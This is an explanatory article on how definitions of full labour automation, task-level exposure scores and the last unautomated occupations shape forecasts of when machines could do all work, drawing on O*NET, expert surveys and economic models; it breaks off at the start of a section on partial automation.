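# How the remaining unautomated occupations shape forecasts of full labour automation

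## What would count as full automation of work

Full automation of work is the hypothetical point at which machines could do every job that people now do, better and at lower cost. Economists, AI researchers and forecasting groups have predicted dates for it that lie decades apart. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about technology, and partly because they use different definitions of which work counts and what a machine must achieve before a job counts as automatable. Under any strict definition, full automation arrives only when the last occupation becomes automatable, so the forecast depends heavily on the jobs that take longest to automate.

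### Tasks and occupations

Labour economists usually study automation task by task. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, follows the economist David Autor in defining a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output", such as moving an object or performing a calculation. An occupation is a category of job in an official classification, made up of many tasks and of responsibilities that may not be listed anywhere. US federal agencies sort workers by the Standard Occupational Classification. The Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement Part A* explains that the Department can define more detailed occupations within these categories for O*NET, its database of occupations and of the tasks and abilities each involves.

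Most research on which jobs AI could do starts from O*NET. O*NET's *Task Statements* lists 18,838 tasks in the current release, each belonging to exactly one occupation. A task is "core" if at least 67% of the workers surveyed call it relevant and they rate its importance at least 3 out of 5 on average. All other tasks are "supplemental".

O*NET's task list for *Heavy and Tractor-Trailer Truck Drivers* has 29 tasks, 21 of them core, and only three consist of driving or manoeuvring the truck. The rest include checking the load's paperwork, coupling trailers, logging hours, changing tyres at the roadside, collecting signatures and payment, and providing food or water for livestock. A truck that drove itself perfectly between depots would still not do most of these tasks. Driving takes up most of the day, but the importance ratings don't reflect this. Workers rate checking the paperwork at 91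 out of 100 and driving at 87.

Many researchers score tasks or occupations for exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could perform or speed up. These scores do not indicate when automation would happen, and they are not forecasts of job loss. As Epoch AI points out, much of this literature also does not distinguish technology that does a whole task from technology that makes a worker faster or lets a less skilled worker do the same task. Full automation requires technology that does the whole task.

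### The survey definitions

The most widely used definitions come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among people who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the 2023 round, in which some of the 2,778 respondents answered a question about tasks and others answered one about occupations.

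High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once "unaided machines" can do every task "better and more cheaply" than people can. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), an occupation is fully automatable when machines could be built to do it better than people and at lower cost. Respondents placed FAOL about 70 years after HLMI, although the two should nearly coincide. Grace and colleagues reason that an occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, or are close to it.

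What counts as full automation depends heavily on the conditions in these definitions. "Unaided" excludes work done by a person with an AI assistant, however little the person does. "Better and more cheaply" requires both, so on a literal reading a machine that does equally good work at a tenth of the price meets only the cost condition.

The price condition can delay automation long after machines are able to do the work. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models firms that can choose how much of a visual task to hand to computer vision. The cost of accuracy rises steeply near the human level, since extra data, larger models and longer training each bring diminishing returns. In the calibrated model, most firms with a task worth automating do best to automate part of it and leave the least predictable cases to people. But if many users share the cost through a common AI service,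 more tasks become worth automating, and a higher degree of automation becomes the best choice.

Respondents also read the instruction "Ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", with jury service as an example. No machine can be a juror while juries must consist of people, however well it weighs evidence, so without this instruction a single role of that kind could postpone full automation for ever. The instruction excludes only aspects of the work, not whole occupations. A patient may want a human nurse simply because the nurse is human, and respondents should ignore that wish but still count tasks such as lifting the patient and noticing a change in breathing. Each respondent has to decide where comfort ends and care begins, and those who decide differently are forecasting the dates of somewhat different events.

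The last instruction is "Think feasibility, not adoption". Feasibility means that machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone uses them. Adoption means that machines replace people in doing the work. In separate questions about 39 individual tasks, the survey counts a task as feasible when "one of the best resourced labs could implement" it within a year if the lab chose to. The FAOL question has no such time limit.

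Feasibility is hard to observe directly. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests models on realistic tasks from a wide range of jobs, and Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on it while the measured economic effects of AI stayed muted. Epoch AI takes this mismatch as a sign that the benchmark misses much of what the jobs involve. Slow adoption would produce the same mismatch, so neither the benchmark score nor the muted economic effects can prove whether automation is feasible.

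### Why the average occupation says little

Write $T_i$ for the year in which occupation $i$ becomes fully automatable. With $n$ occupations, the date of full automation is

$$T_{\text{FAOL}} = \max(T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n).$$

*Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,016 occupations in the O*NET classification. Suppose that 1,015 of them become automatable at the start of 2035 and the last one at the start of 2090. The average date is then about three weeks into 2035 and the median is the start of 2035, but full automation comes in 2090. If faster progress brings the 1,015 forward by five years, the average date becomes about five years earlier, but full automation still comes in 2090. If instead the last occupation becomes automatable at the start of 2035 with the others, full automation comes 55 years earlier, while the average date moves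 by only about three weeks.

The average date at which occupations are automated predicts the date for the last one well only if the dates are close together. A cheap general system that could learn any job might make nearly all occupations automatable within a few years of each other. Much of the disagreement about full automation is about whether to expect this.

The list of tasks also changes over time. O*NET added or updated "emerging tasks" for 49 occupations in its latest release, and automation tends to create new tasks around the ones it takes over. A forecaster who writes "every task" has to mean either the tasks of a given year or whatever tasks people are doing when the forecast is met, and new tasks can delay full automation under the second definition.

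### Narrower endpoints

Many forecasts that sound like forecasts of full automation have an easier target, such as "all cognitive work", which leaves out physical labour. That omission could matter a great deal. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) takes its title partly from the old observation that skills people find effortless, such as grasping and walking, are often the hardest for machines. In its model, computing power grows steadily, and machines take over a kind of work once there is enough computing power to replace the whole supply of human labour for it. The model assumes that physical work needs far more computing per hour of labour replaced. In one illustrative calibration, machines can do all cognitive work after about 11.5 years but physical work only much later, by year 100. The gap follows directly from that assumption, so the example shows how far apart the two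 endpoints could be but is not evidence that they will be that far apart.

"All remote work" is close to "all cognitive work" but excludes thinking that has to happen on site. Epoch AI defines remote work as work that a person can do entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. Benchmarks of remote work are narrower still. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which tests AI agents on freelance projects, leaves out work that requires dealing with a client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. An AI could therefore score 100% and still do worse than people at much remote work.

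OpenAI's charter uses the phrase "most economically valuable work" in its definition of artificial general intelligence. Taken literally, "most" means more than half, and "economically valuable" suggests weighting work by what it earns. Machines could meet that threshold while still being unable to do the work of hundreds of occupations.

Other forecasters choose a threshold such as 90% or 99% of tasks, sometimes counting only the tasks that existed in a stated year. Meeting such a threshold could still leave many occupations only partly automatable. At 99%, 188 of O*NET's 18,838 tasks would remain. Those tasks could make up the whole of six or seven occupations with task lists as long as truck driving's, or they could be spread across 188 occupations, none of which would then be fully automatable. At 90%, almost 1,900 tasks would remain, which is more than the number of occupations, so it's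 possible that no occupation would be fully automatable.

### Percentages of what?

Forecasters who set an endpoint below 100% need to specify whether the percentage is of tasks, occupations, hours of work, or the wages paid for those hours (the wage bill). The choice can make a large difference for any endpoint except 100%, where nothing is left over on any measure.

A hypothetical economy has five occupations, 1,000 hours of work a week, and a technology that does routine work with text and numbers.

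| Occupation | Tasks machines can do | Hours a week | Hours on those tasks | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | 10 of 10 | 100 | 100 | $25 |
| Analyst | 4 of 10 | 100 | 80 | $60 |
| Shop assistant | 8 of 20 | 400 | 80 | $15 |
| Truck driver | 8 of 20 | 300 | 30 | $20 |
| Nurse | 10 of 20 | 100 | 20 | $45 |

Machines can do 40 of the 80 tasks, or 50%. They can do every task in one of the five occupations, or 20%. The tasks they can do take up 310 of the 1,000 hours, or 31%, and account for $10,000 of the $25,000 weekly wage bill, or 40%. All four figures describe the same technology on the same day. The task figure is high because nurses and drivers have many small clerical duties, and the wage figure exceeds the hours figure because analysts are well paid. None of the four indicates when a machine will be able to do the rest of the nurse's job.

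Real estimates diverge in the same way. Epoch AI had the language model GPT-4o label every O*NET task as remote or not. It labelled 34% of them remote, but only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labelled remote. An earlier study by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman found that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely from home, and that these jobs accounted for 46% of wages. The two studies used different standards for what can be done remotely, so the 34% and the 37% are not strictly comparable. Within each study, however, the gap comes only from what is counted, which is tasks or occupations in the first and jobs or wages in the second.

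The number of workers in an occupation matters as well as their pay. O*NET lists 24 tasks for retail salespersons and puts their employment at 3,998,100 in 2025, with median pay of $35,410. In a count of occupations, they make up about 0.1 per cent of the total, the same as an occupation with a few thousand workers.

### Estimating hours

Hours are arguably the most natural denominator, but O*NET's *Task Ratings* cover the importance, relevance and frequency of tasks, not how long they take. Some researchers instead weight tasks by importance. A much-cited approach gives core tasks a weight of 1 and supplemental tasks 0.5, but the distinction between core and supplemental tasks explains only 1.3% of the variation in the time estimates that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later produced.

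Their method splits the daily time $s$ that a worker spends on a task into two factors:

$$s = w \times f,$$

where $f$ is how many times a day the worker does the task and $w$ is how long it takes each time. O*NET's frequency ratings supply $f$. No public dataset supplies $w$, and when the team asked a language model for durations outright, the answers added up to more than the working week. So they asked it only which of two tasks takes longer, built a ranking for each occupation from the answers, and solved for durations that respect the ranking and fill a seven-hour day. Where several solutions fitted, they chose the one with the widest gap between the longest and the shortest task. In 64% of the 876 occupations they had to drop part of the ranking before any solution would fit.

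As a check, the team had 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations rank their own tasks. These rankings matched the estimates moderately well, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.66 (1 means identical order), about as closely as a typical worker's ranking matched the group's. This is decent evidence for the order of the tasks but weaker evidence for the hours. All five were office occupations, including law and software development, so the check doesn't cover the estimates for manual work.

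The new weights change some results considerably. By the core-and-supplemental method, 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed to AI, mostly treatment plans, records and referrals, but these take up only 16% of working time. For actuaries, 37% of tasks are highly exposed, and they fill 89% of working time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues caution that even a score this high does not necessarily mean machines could take over the whole occupation. The remaining 11% of an actuary's time includes negotiating terms and testifying before public agencies, and under the FAOL definition the occupation stays unautomated until machines can do those tasks too.

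## Scoring tasks and occupations for how automatable they are

Researchers cannot know in advance when an occupation will become automatable, so they score occupations and tasks for how automatable they seem. The raters have been AI experts, crowdworkers and, more recently, language models. How well a low score predicts that work will be among the last to be automated depends on the question the raters answered and the technology they had in mind.

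### Whole occupations, yes or no

The first general score for AI across the whole economy treated each occupation as a unit. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) reduced the 903 occupations then in O*NET to 702 that match US employment statistics. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these by hand after reading each occupation's tasks and job description. An occupation got a 1 if the group thought that state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They labelled only occupations they felt sure about. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, count 37 of the 70 as labelled 1.

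This standard is nearly as strict as the survey definition of full automation, since a single task that machines cannot do is enough for a score of 0. However, it leaves out cost.

To extend the labels to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne named three "engineering bottlenecks", kinds of work that machines found hard, and chose nine O*NET variables to measure them:

- perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces or awkward positions
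- creative intelligence: originality, and knowledge of the fine arts
- social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others

A classifier then learned from the 70 labelled occupations how these nine ratings go with the labels. They used a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical method that can fit curved relationships. It gives every occupation a number $f$, which a standard formula turns into a probability:

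$$P(\text{automatable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}.$$

An $f$ of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and an $f$ of about 0.85 gives 0.7, the point above which Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk. They tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the other half, repeating this a hundred times. It scored 0.894 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The nine ratings therefore reproduce the group's opinions well, but this test doesn't establish whether those opinions are right.

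High-risk occupations accounted for 47% of US jobs in 2010. Another 19% of jobs were at medium risk, and 33% were at low risk, with a probability of automation below 0.3. Frey and Osborne said the high-risk jobs were potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". They also suggested reading the probabilities as "a rough timeline", in which a first wave of automation would affect the high-risk occupations, a plateau would follow, and the remaining occupations would be automated as engineers overcame the bottlenecks.

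The timeline is the weakest part of the work, because nothing in the method connects the probability to years. The probability measures how closely an occupation resembles those the group labelled 1. Coelli and Borland argue that the plateau is probably an artefact. The formula pushes scores towards 0 and 1, and the group had labelled about half of its occupations each way, so few occupations could end up in the middle. The headline share of high-risk jobs also depends heavily on the cut-off, falling from 64% at 0.5 to 31% at 0.9.

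Coelli and Borland also doubt some of the labels. The group gave accountants and auditors a 1, although their listed tasks include interviewing staff and interpreting how an organisation is performing. Assuming "enough data" ignores the work of collecting it, which is a substantial part of many professional jobs. The physical bottlenecks don't behave as expected either, since occupations that need more dexterity received higher probabilities of automation on average. A bottleneck should block automation by itself, however easy the rest of the job is to automate, and Coelli and Borland find it unclear whether the classifier can represent that.

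### From 47% to 9%

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, kept the scores from 2013 but applied them to individual workers. They used PIAAC, an international survey that asks adults about their skills and what they do at work. The survey records occupations only in broad groups, so each American worker in it matched several of Frey and Osborne's scores. Arntz and colleagues dealt with this in steps:

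1. They gave all of a worker's possible scores equal weight.
2. They fitted an equation that predicts the score from the worker's tasks, education, income, firm size and other characteristics.
3. They shifted weight towards whichever possible score lay closest to the prediction, then refitted the equation, and repeated this until the weights settled.

The final equation gave 9% of US workers an automatability score of 70% or above. The average for 21 OECD countries was also 9%, with a range from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria.

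Arntz and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between workers with the same job title. Bookkeeping clerks score 98% in the 2013 ranking, yet only 24% of them do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespersons, who score 92%, the figure is 4%. Most people in these supposedly high-risk occupations therefore do some work that was hard for machines at the time.

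Coelli and Borland think that the coarse survey data explain most of the gap. PIAAC distinguishes only 39 occupation groups, too few to separate occupations that are easy to automate from those that are hard. Suppose one group combines two occupations of equal size, with scores of 0.95 and 0.35. Scored by occupation, half of the workers are above 0.7. If the two occupations cannot be distinguished from the survey answers, everyone gets the average of 0.65 and nobody is above 0.7. The predictions of Arntz and colleagues did move away from both extremes, as one would expect from such averaging. The figures for bookkeepers and salespersons show that hard-to-automate tasks are common in high-risk occupations, but not that these tasks brought the estimate down from 47% to 9%.

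The lower figure rests on the same 70 labels, so it is not independent evidence of what machines can do. A job with a score of 65% counts among the other 91% of jobs, which means that share does not measure how many jobs will resist automation.

### Rating one task at a time

Later researchers asked about tasks directly. Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019), in *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, showed 156 experts five occupations each, with the five most important tasks of each occupation. The experts judged whether technology that existed at the time could automate each task, on a four-point scale:

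- 1: not automatable today
- 2: mostly not automatable, with a human doing most of it
- 3: could be mostly automated, with a human still needed
- 4: completely automatable

The experts gave 4,599 ratings. Duckworth and colleagues combined these using a method that gives more weight to experts who tend to agree with the others. They then extended the scores to 2,067 work activities, using the skills, knowledge and abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation. Work activities are more general than tasks and often occur in several occupations.

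Sewing and assembling garments scored 4.00, and routing mail 3.82. Choreographing dances scored 1.19, and teaching college humanities courses 1.06. Individual scores are not very reliable, since the model came within half a point of the experts' combined rating 64.5% of the time, compared with 57.5% for guessing the average for every activity.

Duckworth and colleagues scored each occupation by averaging the scores of its activities, weighted by importance. This average is a poor guide to whether anything is left for people to do. A job with five equally important activities, four scored 4 and one scored 1, averages 3.4. That is the same score as production work, their highest-scoring group of occupations, even though a person must still do the fifth activity.

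In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues wrote a rubric specifically for large language models. As Epoch AI describes it, a task counts as exposed if ChatGPT or a similar system could at least double a worker's speed at it. Physical skills were unexposed by definition. GPT-4 and people with experience of such models each rated O*NET tasks, and their ratings agreed closely. Mathematicians, accountants and journalists were among the most exposed.

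This rubric defines a high score more clearly than most, but a task can pass its test and still need a person every time it is done.

In one of the newest scoring systems, the International Labour Organization sorts occupations into exposure gradients by the average score of their tasks and how widely those scores vary. A wide spread reveals hard tasks that a high average would hide. *AI and jobs*, a review of the field by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports high AI exposure for 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries and 0.4% in low-income ones. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now has its own classification, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026).

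Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, had a language model rate 18,797 O*NET tasks separately for 124 countries. The model had to consider whether current technology, including robots and ordinary software, could take over work at adequate quality, reliability and cost under local conditions. The scale has four levels:

- 0: no credible way to save labour on the core of the task
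- 1: technology may help, but does not much reduce the human work
- 2: machines can take over a meaningful share, while people remain central
- 3: machines can take over a large share, or most of the task

If levels 2 and 3 count as exposed, the share of exposed tasks ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. In low-income countries, 43.2% of the ratings are unexposed under local conditions but exposed under American ones. Suitable technology exists for those tasks, but local obstacles such as missing machinery or records kept on paper prevent its use. South Sudan's unexposed share of 96.7% therefore greatly overstates how many tasks machines cannot do.

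### One task under three rubrics

One of the tasks Duckworth and colleagues asked their experts about is done by diagnostic medical sonographers, who take ultrasound images. The sonographer must give the physician the images with a spoken or written summary of the findings. Suppose this takes ten minutes, and new software can draft the summary instantly, but a sonographer must still check the draft against the images.

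On the four-point expert scale, the task would probably get a 3, meaning mostly automated but with a human still needed. Under the rubric for language models, the task is exposed if checking takes four minutes, because the sonographer is then more than twice as fast, but unexposed if checking takes six minutes with the same software. On Garg and colleagues' scale, the task would be at level 2 in a well-equipped hospital, but could be at level 1 or 0 in a country where few hospitals have digital images or records.

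If the software improves until no one needs to check it, the task's expert rating rises from 3 to 4. Its rating under the language-model rubric doesn't change if it was already exposed. In the Atlas the task reaches level 3, but so would a task that machines can do a large share of and people must finish. Only the 2019 scale has a grade reserved for complete automation, which is the only grade that counts towards the strict endpoint. A forecaster can't add up the exposed tasks on the other two scales and treat the rest as the remaining human work, because many of the exposed tasks would still need people.

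### How far the measures agree

Epoch AI compared several of these scores with three others based on quite different evidence. Felten and colleagues linked progress on AI benchmarks to the abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had crowdworkers use 23 questions to rate how suitable work activities are for machine learning. Webb measured how much the wording of AI patents overlaps with that of task descriptions.

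The scores for individual occupations barely agreed. The closest pair among the AI-focused measures was Felten's and Brynjolfsson's, and even there one score explained only 8% of the variation in the other. The ratings by Duckworth and colleagues mostly tracked an older measure of how routine a job is. The lowest-scoring work is the most relevant to full automation, and it differs from one measure to the next:

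| Score | What earns a high score | Examples of low-scoring work |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Resembling occupations that experts thought fully automatable | Recreational therapists, emergency management directors |
| Duckworth and colleagues | Existing technology could do the activity | Teaching humanities, choreographing dances |
| Felten and colleagues | Needing abilities linked to AI benchmarks | Dancers, fitness trainers, masons' helpers |
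| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Suiting machine learning | Massage therapists, archaeologists, plasterers |
| Webb | Resembling the text of AI patents | Animal caretakers, mail carriers, performers |
| Eloundou and colleagues | A language model at least doubles the worker's speed | Athletes, agricultural equipment operators |

The measures overlap somewhat, mainly in building work and the performing arts, partly because of how they are designed. A rubric that excludes physical skills from the start will rank athletes at the bottom regardless of what robots can do, so its agreement with another measure about physical jobs is weak evidence that those jobs are hard to automate.

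Newer scores match each other better. Garg and colleagues' ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with GPT-4's ratings under the 2023 language-model rubric, across 18,739 tasks, and 0.75 with human ratings under the same rubric, across 98 tasks. Squaring these correlations gives about 29% and 57% of the variation in common, compared with 8% for the earlier pair. But two language models can make the same mistakes, and Garg and colleagues warn that agreement between models does not prove a measure valid. The human comparison avoids much of this problem, though 98 tasks is a small sample.

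del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also find that AI exposure measures converge on high-wage jobs as the most exposed. That is agreement about where AI can help most today. It leaves open which jobs will hold out longest.

### What a low score means

A low score means that the raters, or a model trained on their answers, did not rate the work as something a given technology could do. It doesn't show when the work could be automated or how much the technology would have to improve. The only methods in Epoch AI's review that produce dates are surveys that ask experts to name a year or to estimate what share of tasks could be automated by a given year.

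Which occupations seem hard to automate also changes when researchers repeat the exercise. Duckworth and colleagues found that programming and technology design were two of the three features that most lowered an activity's automatability score. They remarked that the experts who answered were "relatively safe, or misperceive themselves to be". Four years later, blockchain engineers scored among the most exposed occupations under the language-model rubric.

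The bottlenecks of 2013 have aged in a similar way. Frey and Osborne wrote that chat programs still could not convince judges that they were human, and thought it unlikely that occupations requiring a high degree of creative intelligence would be automated "in the next decades". *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, reviews how robotics, language models and other generative AI have since narrowed all three bottlenecks. The bottlenecks have not disappeared, and some occupations still resist automation. But anyone who expected the low-risk third of jobs in 2013 to remain human work would have relied on assumptions that became much weaker within about ten years.

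Comparing an old score with a new one can also make work look less automatable than before, simply because the scoring method changed. The 2019 model rated sewing as completely automatable, but the 2023 rubric counts it as unexposed because it is physical work. To measure whether the remaining work is shrinking, researchers have to apply the same rubric again with newer technology in mind. The consultancy McKinsey came close to this in 2023, when it broadly repeated its 2017 method with generative AI included. According to Epoch AI, McKinsey's new estimates had the technology spreading significantly faster. The underlying ratings are proprietary, so outsiders cannot see which tasks' ratings changed.

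### Scores and later employment

Employment also depends on adoption, demand and population. But if a score ranks occupations in roughly the right order and employers automate what they can, employment should grow more slowly in the occupations ranked most automatable than in the rest.

Coelli and Borland tested Frey and Osborne's automation score on 701 US occupations between 2013 and 2018. An increase in the probability of automation from 0 to 1 was associated with 6.6 percentage points less employment growth over the five years. After they controlled for an existing, simpler classification of jobs as routine or non-routine and manual or cognitive, the difference shrank to 2.7 points, with a standard error of 2.9, so it could easily be zero. Employment in high-risk occupations still grew by about 7.4% overall. The number of personal care aides, another high-risk occupation, nearly doubled,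 from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

In 2022, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics instead collected 27 occupations that well-known works on automation had used as examples of jobs at risk. Total employment in these occupations grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, slightly more than the 6.6% for all occupations. Employment of interpreters and translators grew by 49%. Employment fell by 51% for telemarketers and 41% for computer programmers, but both had already fallen by more than 30% in the decade before, so AI is not needed to explain the trend. The Bureau projected growth of 1.6% for the 27 occupations between 2019 and 2029, compared with 3.7% for all jobs.

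This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in those jobs before 2018, but weaker evidence against the 2013 scores, because the 27 occupations are other writers' examples rather than the full ranking. The Bureau also treats the 47% as a forecast that jobs would fall by that much over twenty years, but Frey and Osborne estimated how much employment was technically at risk and explicitly declined to forecast how the mix of occupations would change.

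*Rethinking Automation Risk* (2026) extends the comparison to 2019–2024 and adds a newer score based on how people use Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Occupations with high Copilot-based scores, where AI could help with the work, gained both employment and pay overall. As expected, occupations with high or moderate probabilities under the 2013 method had weaker employment than low-risk ones, although pay rose in every risk group. The period includes the pandemic, and ChatGPT appeared only near the end of 2022, so most of the period provides little evidence of how language models affect employment.

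Data from individual firms give the scores a little more support. Epoch AI cites a study of job advertisements by Acemoglu and colleagues, which found that companies more exposed to AI advertised more AI jobs and fewer of the jobs that AI might affect. The result held under the scores of Felten, Webb and Brynjolfsson, though less firmly under Brynjolfsson's. The three scores hardly agree about individual occupations, so the study supports a broad link between exposure and hiring more than it supports any one ranking.

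Garg and colleagues tested whether people in a country use Anthropic's Claude relatively more for activities that score higher in that country. They found a modest association for broad groups of activities, 0.19 on a standardised scale, but almost none for individual tasks, at about 0.02. The scores therefore seem to be more informative about groups of tasks than about single ones, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use them to pick out the last few tasks to be automated.

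The employment tests are also useful mainly for judging the top of the rankings, where machines should already be having an effect. If an occupation at the bottom kept all its workers through 2024, that does not show whether machines will become able to do its work in 2030 or in 2090.

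## Why occupations outlast most of their tasks

Forecasters need a rule for combining task scores into a forecast about an occupation. The usual rules treat the tasks in a job as independent, and they fail mainly because most tasks depend on each other.

### Averages and thresholds

The simplest rule is linear, so if machines can do 80% of a job, employers need 80% less of it. *Automation and occupational mobility* (2019), a model of how workers move between occupations, applies this rule by treating an occupation's automation score as the fraction of its hours that employers no longer need. One of its two sets of scores is Frey and Osborne's, which are probabilities that machines could do a whole job. The model therefore treats an 80% probability as a certain loss of 80% of the job's hours, which is a different claim.

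A threshold rule instead counts an occupation as affected once enough of its tasks are exposed. Imas recounts in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models, and about 19% at least half.

Only a threshold of 100% matches the FAOL definition, and it is hard to meet. Suppose a job has 20 tasks, and each has a 95% chance of being automatable by 2040. On average, machines will be able to do 19 of them. But if the chances are independent, the probability that machines can do all 20 is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. For a job with 29 tasks, like truck driving, it is 23%. The true probability would be higher, because real tasks are not independent and one advance often makes several of them automatable.

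Imas objects to averaging across tasks because it relies on the assumption that automating one task doesn't affect the value of the others. This assumption is wrong for most jobs. For example, a cook who follows most of the steps in a recipe but skips the rest may produce a dish that isn't worth eating.

### When tasks multiply

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a theory of production in which every step has to go well for the product to be worth anything. He named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the theory to jobs. A job has $n$ tasks, and its output is the product of their qualities:

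$$Y = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n.$$

A worker has $h$ hours to divide among the tasks. The quality of a task done by hand is the worker's productivity $a$ times the hours spent on it, so a worker who divides the day equally achieves $ah/n$ on each. A machine does a task at a fixed quality $\theta$, and the worker then spends no time on it. After machines take over $k$ tasks, output is

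$$Y = \theta^k \left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}.$$

Gans and Goldfarb call the extra attention to the remaining tasks the "focus" mechanism, and its effect can be large. Suppose a job has ten tasks and the worker's starting quality is 1 on each. If a machine takes over one task, the worker has 11% more time for each of the other nine, which multiplies their combined quality by about 2.6. Output therefore rises even if the machine does its task at only 40% of the worker's starting quality.

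As machines take over more of the job, the worker gets better at what is left, and a machine has to be better too before it is worth using:

| Tasks the worker still does | Quality a machine needs to raise output by taking over one more |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 10 |

A machine exactly as good as the original worker would take over six tasks but not the last. To take over that one without lowering output, it would have to be ten times as good, because the worker would now be doing that task all day.

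These figures are based on quality rising in proportion to time, without limit. A radiologist who has ten times as long for each scan will not read it ten times as well. If quality stopped improving at twice its original level, a machine would need a quality of only 2 to take over the last task. The table also leaves out costs, including the whole wage saved when a machine takes over the last task.

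The gain from automating one task depends on what happens to the others, so firms may adopt several tools at once even when the technology improves smoothly. Partial automation can also raise a worker's pay. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks complement each other, exposure scores that simply add up tasks will overstate how many workers machines displace. Some evidence from firms supports this. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* cites a study by Hampole and colleagues, who found that higher average exposure reduced demand for labour, but that exposure concentrated in a few tasks could increase it, as workers moved to their other tasks.

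### The last ten per cent

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". He meant that the remaining work could expand to fill the day while workers became far more productive. Gans replied in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that this is only one possible outcome. Lawyers who no longer review routine documents might spend more time on strategy, offer a better service at a lower price and attract more clients. Or there might be less legal work for people to do, and fewer lawyers.

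Which of these happens depends heavily on demand. Suppose a service consists of ten tasks that take equal time, and machines take over nine of them at negligible cost. Each unit of the service now needs a tenth of the labour, and if competition passes on the whole saving, its price also falls tenfold. Let $\varepsilon$ be the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If it is constant, sales grow by a factor of $10^{\varepsilon}$, and employment changes by

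$$\frac{10^{\varepsilon}}{10} = 10^{\varepsilon - 1}.$$

| Demand elasticity $\varepsilon$ | Sales, relative to the start | Employment, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 3.2 |

The same technology can therefore eliminate two thirds of the jobs in an occupation or triple them. But in all three cases machines can do nine of the ten tasks, and the occupation is equally far from full automation. Employment figures alone can't show how far that is.

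Assuming that the tasks take equal time often overstates how much labour automation saves. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), which studies the automation of governance reviews, points out that one cannot tell from success on routine cases whether the remaining cases take more labour than average. If the remaining tenth of the tasks takes up 30% of the hours, price and labour per unit fall only to 0.3 of their old level. Employment then falls to 0.55 of its old level if the demand elasticity is 0.5, and rises to 1.8 times that level if it is 1.5.

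Bank tellers are the usual example of an occupation that survived the automation of a central task. *Automated Teller Machine*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, reports that the number of US tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, while cash machines spread. The US population grew by about half over the same period, so not all of this growth came from cheaper banking.

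Radiology is a more recent example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet radiologists are in higher demand than before, partly because the population is ageing. Besides reading a scan, radiologists check it against the patient's history, decide how urgent it is, communicate the result and sign the report.

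The kind of task that remains affects who can do the job. David Autor and Neil Thompson compared two occupations in which computers took over routine work during the past 40 years. Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* reports that accounting clerks were left with problem-solving and decisions that need specialised training, while inventory clerks were left with work that needs much less training, such as counting and weighing stock. Wages rose and employment fell among accounting clerks, while the opposite happened among inventory clerks. A growing occupation may therefore be one in which machines have taken over the most expert tasks.

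Firms can also divide the remaining tasks among different workers. Gans gives the example of a hospital where AI reads the images. The hospital could have one clinician both consult with other doctors and oversee the AI, or it could split these tasks between two specialists. If hospitals split them, "radiologist" might disappear from the official classification even though people still did them under other titles. A forecaster who only counted occupations would record this as progress towards full automation.

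### Partial and full automation

So far we have assumed that each task is done entirely by a person or entirely by a machine. In practice, firms can also automate part of a task, and they may never have a reason to automate the rest.

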